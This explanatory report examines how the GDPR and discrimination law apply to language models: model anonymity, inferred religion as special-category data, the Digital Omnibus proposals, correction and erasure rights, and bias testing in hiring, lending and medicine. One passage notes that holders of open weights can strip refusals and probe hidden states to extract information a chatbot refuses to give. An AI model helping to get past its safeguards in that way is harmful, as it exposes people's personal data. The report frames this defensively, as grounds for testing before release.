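The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, holds that whether a model is anonymous must be assessed case by case. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in that data, there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract their data directly from the model and an insignificant risk that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or not. Authorities must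 consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. A model designed to provide personal data from its training when asked about specific people can't be anonymous.

The test protects every individual in the training data, so a low average success rate for an attack is not enough to show that a model is anonymous. In the earlier worked example, an advantage of one percentage point could have come from ten people whose religion the model had memorised. The test does not cover people outside the training data. A model could therefore guess about a stranger called Samira and still be anonymous, although the sentence it produces about her could be personal data.

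The two positions have different practical consequences:

| Question | Hamburg Commissioner | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Does the GDPR cover a stored model? | No | Yes, unless the model is anonymous |
| Can people exercise their rights over the model itself? | No, only over inputs and outputs | Potentially, unless the model is anonymous |
| If the developer trained the model unlawfully, does that affect a company that uses it? | No | It can, so the company should check how the developer trained it |

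Later statements and rulings have not settled the matter. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes are not always personal data for everyone, because some recipients can't identify the people. The ruling supports a case-by-case test.

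Courts in copyright cases have disagreed about a similar question, whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they could reproduce, while the High Court in London found that Stability AI's image model did not store copies of its training images. Neither court ruled on personal data, and a faint association between a name and a religion is much less like a stored copy than a lyric the model can reproduce.

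### Is an inferred attribute special-category data?

Article 9 prohibits the processing of special-category data unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice decided the leading case on indirect disclosure, C-184/20, in August 2022. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his private interests, and an ethics commission would have published part of the declaration online, including his partner's name. Readers can usually work out a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The Court held that publishing such data counts as processing special-category data, because people can infer the sensitive fact "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

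Two later rulings extended this reasoning. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if the customer may have bought them for someone else. If a chatbot guesses that Valdenholt, who is Lutheran, is Muslim and tells an employer so, neither the guessing nor the error therefore makes much difference to whether Article 9 applies.

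Whether Article 9 of the GDPR applies is harder to decide when an attribute stays in the model's hidden state. The argument for applying it is that the company runs an automated operation on a person's name, and the result contains information about that person's religion that a probe can read. It does not matter whether the information is accurate or whether the company intended to infer it. The EDPB also accepts that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it.

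The argument against treating hidden states as special-category data is that the Lithuanian case concerned publication to readers who could infer the sensitive information themselves, whereas a hidden state may exist for less than a second and usually nobody looks at it. The name in the prompt also allows much the same inference. If the possibility of inferring religion were enough, every customer list containing the name Samira would be special-category data, and businesses could hardly keep ordinary contact lists.

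None of these rulings concerned a hidden state, so it remains uncertain whether Article 9 applies to one. The case for applying it is much stronger if a company reads the attribute with a probe, stores hidden states that others can probe, or lets the attribute influence a decision. Evidence that a model causally uses an attribute could therefore matter in law even if the attribute never appears in the text.

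#### Sensitive data in training text

Training on text that mentions people's religion raises the same issue more directly. The EDPB's opinion does not analyse Article 9, but it cites two points from the Meta ruling. When a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at collection, processing the whole set is unlawful if even one sensitive item has no exception. The exception for data that people have made public applies only if they clearly meant to make the data available to everyone. A newspaper's mention of Valdenholt's mosque doesn't show that she meant to make her religion public.

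Taken literally, this would make it very hard to train a language model lawfully on text from the web. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne adopted a narrower reading when it refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. It reasoned that the prohibition applies to sensitive data about third parties in those posts only once the person concerned asks for removal.

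### The proposed exception for leftover sensitive data

The European Commission proposed a different solution in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package of changes to digital law. The proposal would add developing and operating AI to the exceptions in Article 9(2), with conditions in a new Article 9(5). Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting special-category data. If they still found some in their datasets or in the model, they would have to remove it. If removal required disproportionate effort, they would have to prevent the data from being used to produce outputs, disclosed or otherwise made available to third parties. LexBlog (2025) describes the exception as narrow and its conditions as stringent.

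The proposal assumes that a model can contain special-category data, which conflicts with Hamburg's position. It is also stricter than a rule against stating an attribute. A model that refused to answer questions about Valdenholt's religion would still not comply if the attribute made her job references less enthusiastic.

The member states' governments agreed their own version in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026, as announced that day in the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), this version covers sensitive data only if they are incidental and left over in the training data, not if a company collects them on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties. The exact wording matters because a duty to keep data from appearing in outputs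 would be weaker than a duty to keep them from influencing outputs.

The governments' version also adds Article 88bis, which allows companies to process personal data for AI without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". Critics have concentrated on this provision. *AI* (2026), by the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb, argues that the provision would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. Cornelißen reads it more narrowly, because legitimate interest already requires companies to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. On either reading, special-category data would still need a separate exception under Article 9.

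As of December 2026, none of these changes is law. Cornelißen reports that the European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026) records that many governments had complained about the lack of an impact assessment, especially for changes to the GDPR. In the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, the board and the EU's data protection supervisor welcome the aim of the exception for leftover sensitive data but ask for a clearer scope.

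One gap in the exception involves guesses based on a first name. The exception deals with sensitive data left over from training, but these guesses arise when someone uses the model, so there may be no leftover data about Valdenholt to find or remove.

### Access, correction and erasure without a record

The GDPR gives people the right to see the data an organisation holds about them, to have it corrected and, in some circumstances, to have it erased. These rights are easy to apply to a customer database, where an employee can open a person's record and change "Muslim" to "Lutheran", but harder to apply to a language model, which has no such record.

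According to the Hamburg Commissioner, someone who enters their own name into a company's chatbot and receives false information can ask the company for access to the prompt and the answer, and for correction or erasure of the data in them, but has no rights over the model. However, deleting a saved answer does not stop the chatbot from giving the same answer to the next user.

If the model contains personal data, the developer has to find another way to respond. It could answer an access request with the results of a repeatable audit, including the prompts and the model version. It could correct a false statement with an output filter or by having the chatbot look the person up. For an erasure request, it could delete the texts from the data for its next model and try unlearning on the current one, though approximate unlearning methods leave traces of the data. The EDPB points out that people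 also have a right to object if the developer relies on legitimate interest.

These methods have the limits described earlier. If the model relies only on Valdenholt's first name, there is nothing to erase, and correcting the output is the only useful remedy. Staufer and Morehouse found high demand for erasure and correction.

A Norwegian case shows that a chatbot can stop making a false statement about someone even though nobody has corrected the model. Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had breached the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete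 the output and adjust the model.

By then, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search, and ChatGPT no longer produced the story. This was an improvement for Holmen, but noyb objected that the false information might remain inside the model, and a search-based answer can't show whether it does. The true details about his town and children don't show where the story came from either, because they could have come from text about him, or some could have been correct by chance.

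### Discrimination law looks at treatment

Anti-discrimination law avoids most of these problems because a claimant doesn't have to show what a model contains. Under the United Kingdom's Equality Act, for example, direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, including one that others wrongly believe they have. If a recruitment tool rejects Valdenholt because it associates her name with Islam, she may have a claim even if she is Lutheran.

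An employer discriminates indirectly when it applies the same rule to everyone, the rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and the employer can't justify it. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a test that civil servants had to pass to be eligible for promotion. The pass rate for Black and minority ethnic candidates was about 40% of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Court held that the claimants did not have to explain why the pass rates differed.

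A model can therefore raise a problem under data protection law but not discrimination law, or the reverse. A model that encodes every applicant's religion but treats all applicants alike may raise a privacy issue, though it gives no ground for a discrimination claim. Marking down applicants who can't work on Friday afternoons may discriminate against Muslims, even if the model encodes nothing about religion and processes no special-category data.

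British law also protects white and male applicants from discrimination. The gaps that Karvonen and Marks found mostly favoured Black and female candidates, so an employer whose tool produced such gaps could face claims from the applicants it disadvantaged. The employer could not defend a claim of direct discrimination by arguing that the effect was small.

Proving discrimination is still difficult, because detecting a small gap takes far more answers than a rejected applicant could collect. The Equality Act helps by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once the claimant has shown facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination. An employer that never tested its tool will find it hard to prove that it did not discriminate.

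### Releasing weights or only outputs

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up control over how people examine them. Users can remove refusals, record hidden states and train probes. Jayaraman and Evans found that looking inside a model can reveal more than its outputs do, and Shrivastava and Holtzman report that it can even reveal information that a chatbot refuses to give. The EDPB accepts that restrictions on outputs may do nothing to prevent direct extraction, and that a public model may need more testing than one available only to a company's employees.

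Before releasing weights, a developer should therefore test the model without its filters and refusals. The tests should cover membership and attribute inference, with results reported at low false-positive rates because averages hide the people most at risk. They should also include probes at the final token of each name, using matched pairs of real people and people who became known only after training. The EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attack tested. A developer that finds sensitive data it can't remove should be especially cautious about release, because the proposed EU exception would require it to keep those data from third parties, and it can't recall weights that others have copied.

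Nearly all the research on hidden states in this field depends on open models, and outsiders can't check closed models in the same way, so the risk is not a general argument against open models. The size of the risk is also uncertain. Without published results from probes for attributes such as named people's religion or health, a developer has no accepted safe level to compare with its own results.

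For a closed model, the developer should test the outputs that users can obtain, including any token probabilities it provides. It should test for indirect disclosure as well as explicit statements, because some of the assistants that Huang, Fu and colleagues tested revealed attributes from the prompt even though they almost never named them.

### Sharing embeddings or hidden states

Companies often convert documents into lists of numbers called embeddings to search them by meaning. Some also send hidden states to another company that runs the rest of the model. Morand and colleagues could often recover a name from the hidden state at the name's last token, even though such numbers look anonymous. Anyone who receives hidden states and a few labelled examples can also train a probe for whatever attribute interests them.

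If the recipient needs only the final result, such as a search ranking or a summary, it is safest to share only that. A company that has to share the numbers the model computes from a text should replace the names in the text before the model processes it. The company should then test whether probes can recover the names or sensitive attributes. These tests should include nonlinear probes and probes within groups, such as people from the same country, because erasure with LEACE can fail against both.

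Whether data is legally personal can also depend on who receives it. Under the Council's proposed Article 25a, as Cornelißen describes it, a company's pseudonymised data would not be personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it, but would become personal again if that recipient passed it to someone who can. A company should therefore record what other data the recipient holds and restrict further sharing by contract. The technical evidence here is limited because Morand and colleagues used the same model to produce and decode the hidden states. The risk may be lower when a recipient has only their average over a long document, since averaging can dilute the information at the name.

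### Names in hiring, lending and medical prompts

In hiring, a model that scores a CV rarely needs the applicant's name. Replacing the name with a neutral label removes that cue with little loss of useful information, but it leaves other clues to race, such as the name of a historically Black college.

An employer should test the exact prompt it plans to use, because realistic details about a company widened the gaps between groups in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. It should swap names on the same CVs, vary the order of candidates and use names with similar numbers of tokens. Disability needs a separate test, because names rarely reveal it and, as Wang and colleagues found, the results for race and gender can go in the opposite direction. If the tool suggests salaries, the employer should test those too. The model's explanations can't replace these tests, because they can leave out the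 influence of race or gender.

The number of tests an employer needs depends on the smallest gap it wants to detect. The earlier figure of 4,400 answers per group was for a 3-point gap, and a 1-point gap would require about 39,000. An employer that runs a few hundred comparisons and finds nothing has ruled out only large effects.

In lending, EU law makes it especially important whether an encoded attribute affects the model's output. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits basing such decisions on special-category data, with narrow exceptions such as explicit consent. Lenders must verify an applicant's identity, but they can do this in a separate system and give the scoring model only financial information.

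Swapping the names on otherwise identical applications would show whether the name affects the score, without the lender having to ask anyone's religion. It would not reveal indirect discrimination through postcodes or spending patterns. Detecting that requires comparing results for real groups. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* describes a separate package of amendments to the EU's AI Act that permits using sensitive data for such checks under certain conditions. Cornelißen reports that this package took effect in July 2026.

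There is less evidence on lending than on hiring. Nayeem and Rafiei included loans among their prompts, but they did not study a bank's real decisions. Lenders should not assume that results from studies of CVs also apply to credit.

In medicine, hiding demographic information could do harm, because sex and sometimes ancestry can be relevant to a diagnosis. A name is an unreliable guide to either. A hospital should leave the name out of the prompt and state a characteristic explicitly when a clinician considers it relevant. It should also test the model on cases that differ only in that characteristic, and ask clinicians whether medical evidence supports each difference in the answers. Ahsan and colleagues' experiments used characteristics stated in the prompt or patched into the model's activations, so the effect of a patient's name remains largely unmeasured.

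### What to document

The EDPB's opinion lists records that authorities should ideally look for when a developer claims its model is anonymous. These include the sources of the training data, the steps taken to reduce identification, any advice from the data protection officer, and who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If the records don't show that those steps were effective, an authority can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even without proof that anyone extracted data from the model.

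A company that uses someone else's model should obtain these records before it starts. It should also ask whether a court or authority has found that the developer trained the model unlawfully, because the EDPB expects it to do more than rely on the developer's word. The Hamburg Commissioner holds that models contain no personal data, but still advises companies to choose suppliers that protect against extraction and to agree in advance who is responsible for what.

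The company should keep a record of its own tests, including the exact prompts, the names it swapped, the number of answers, the size of each gap and the smallest gap the test could have detected. It should repeat the tests whenever the model or the prompt changes, because Wang and colleagues found that further training can alter the effects of race, gender and disability.
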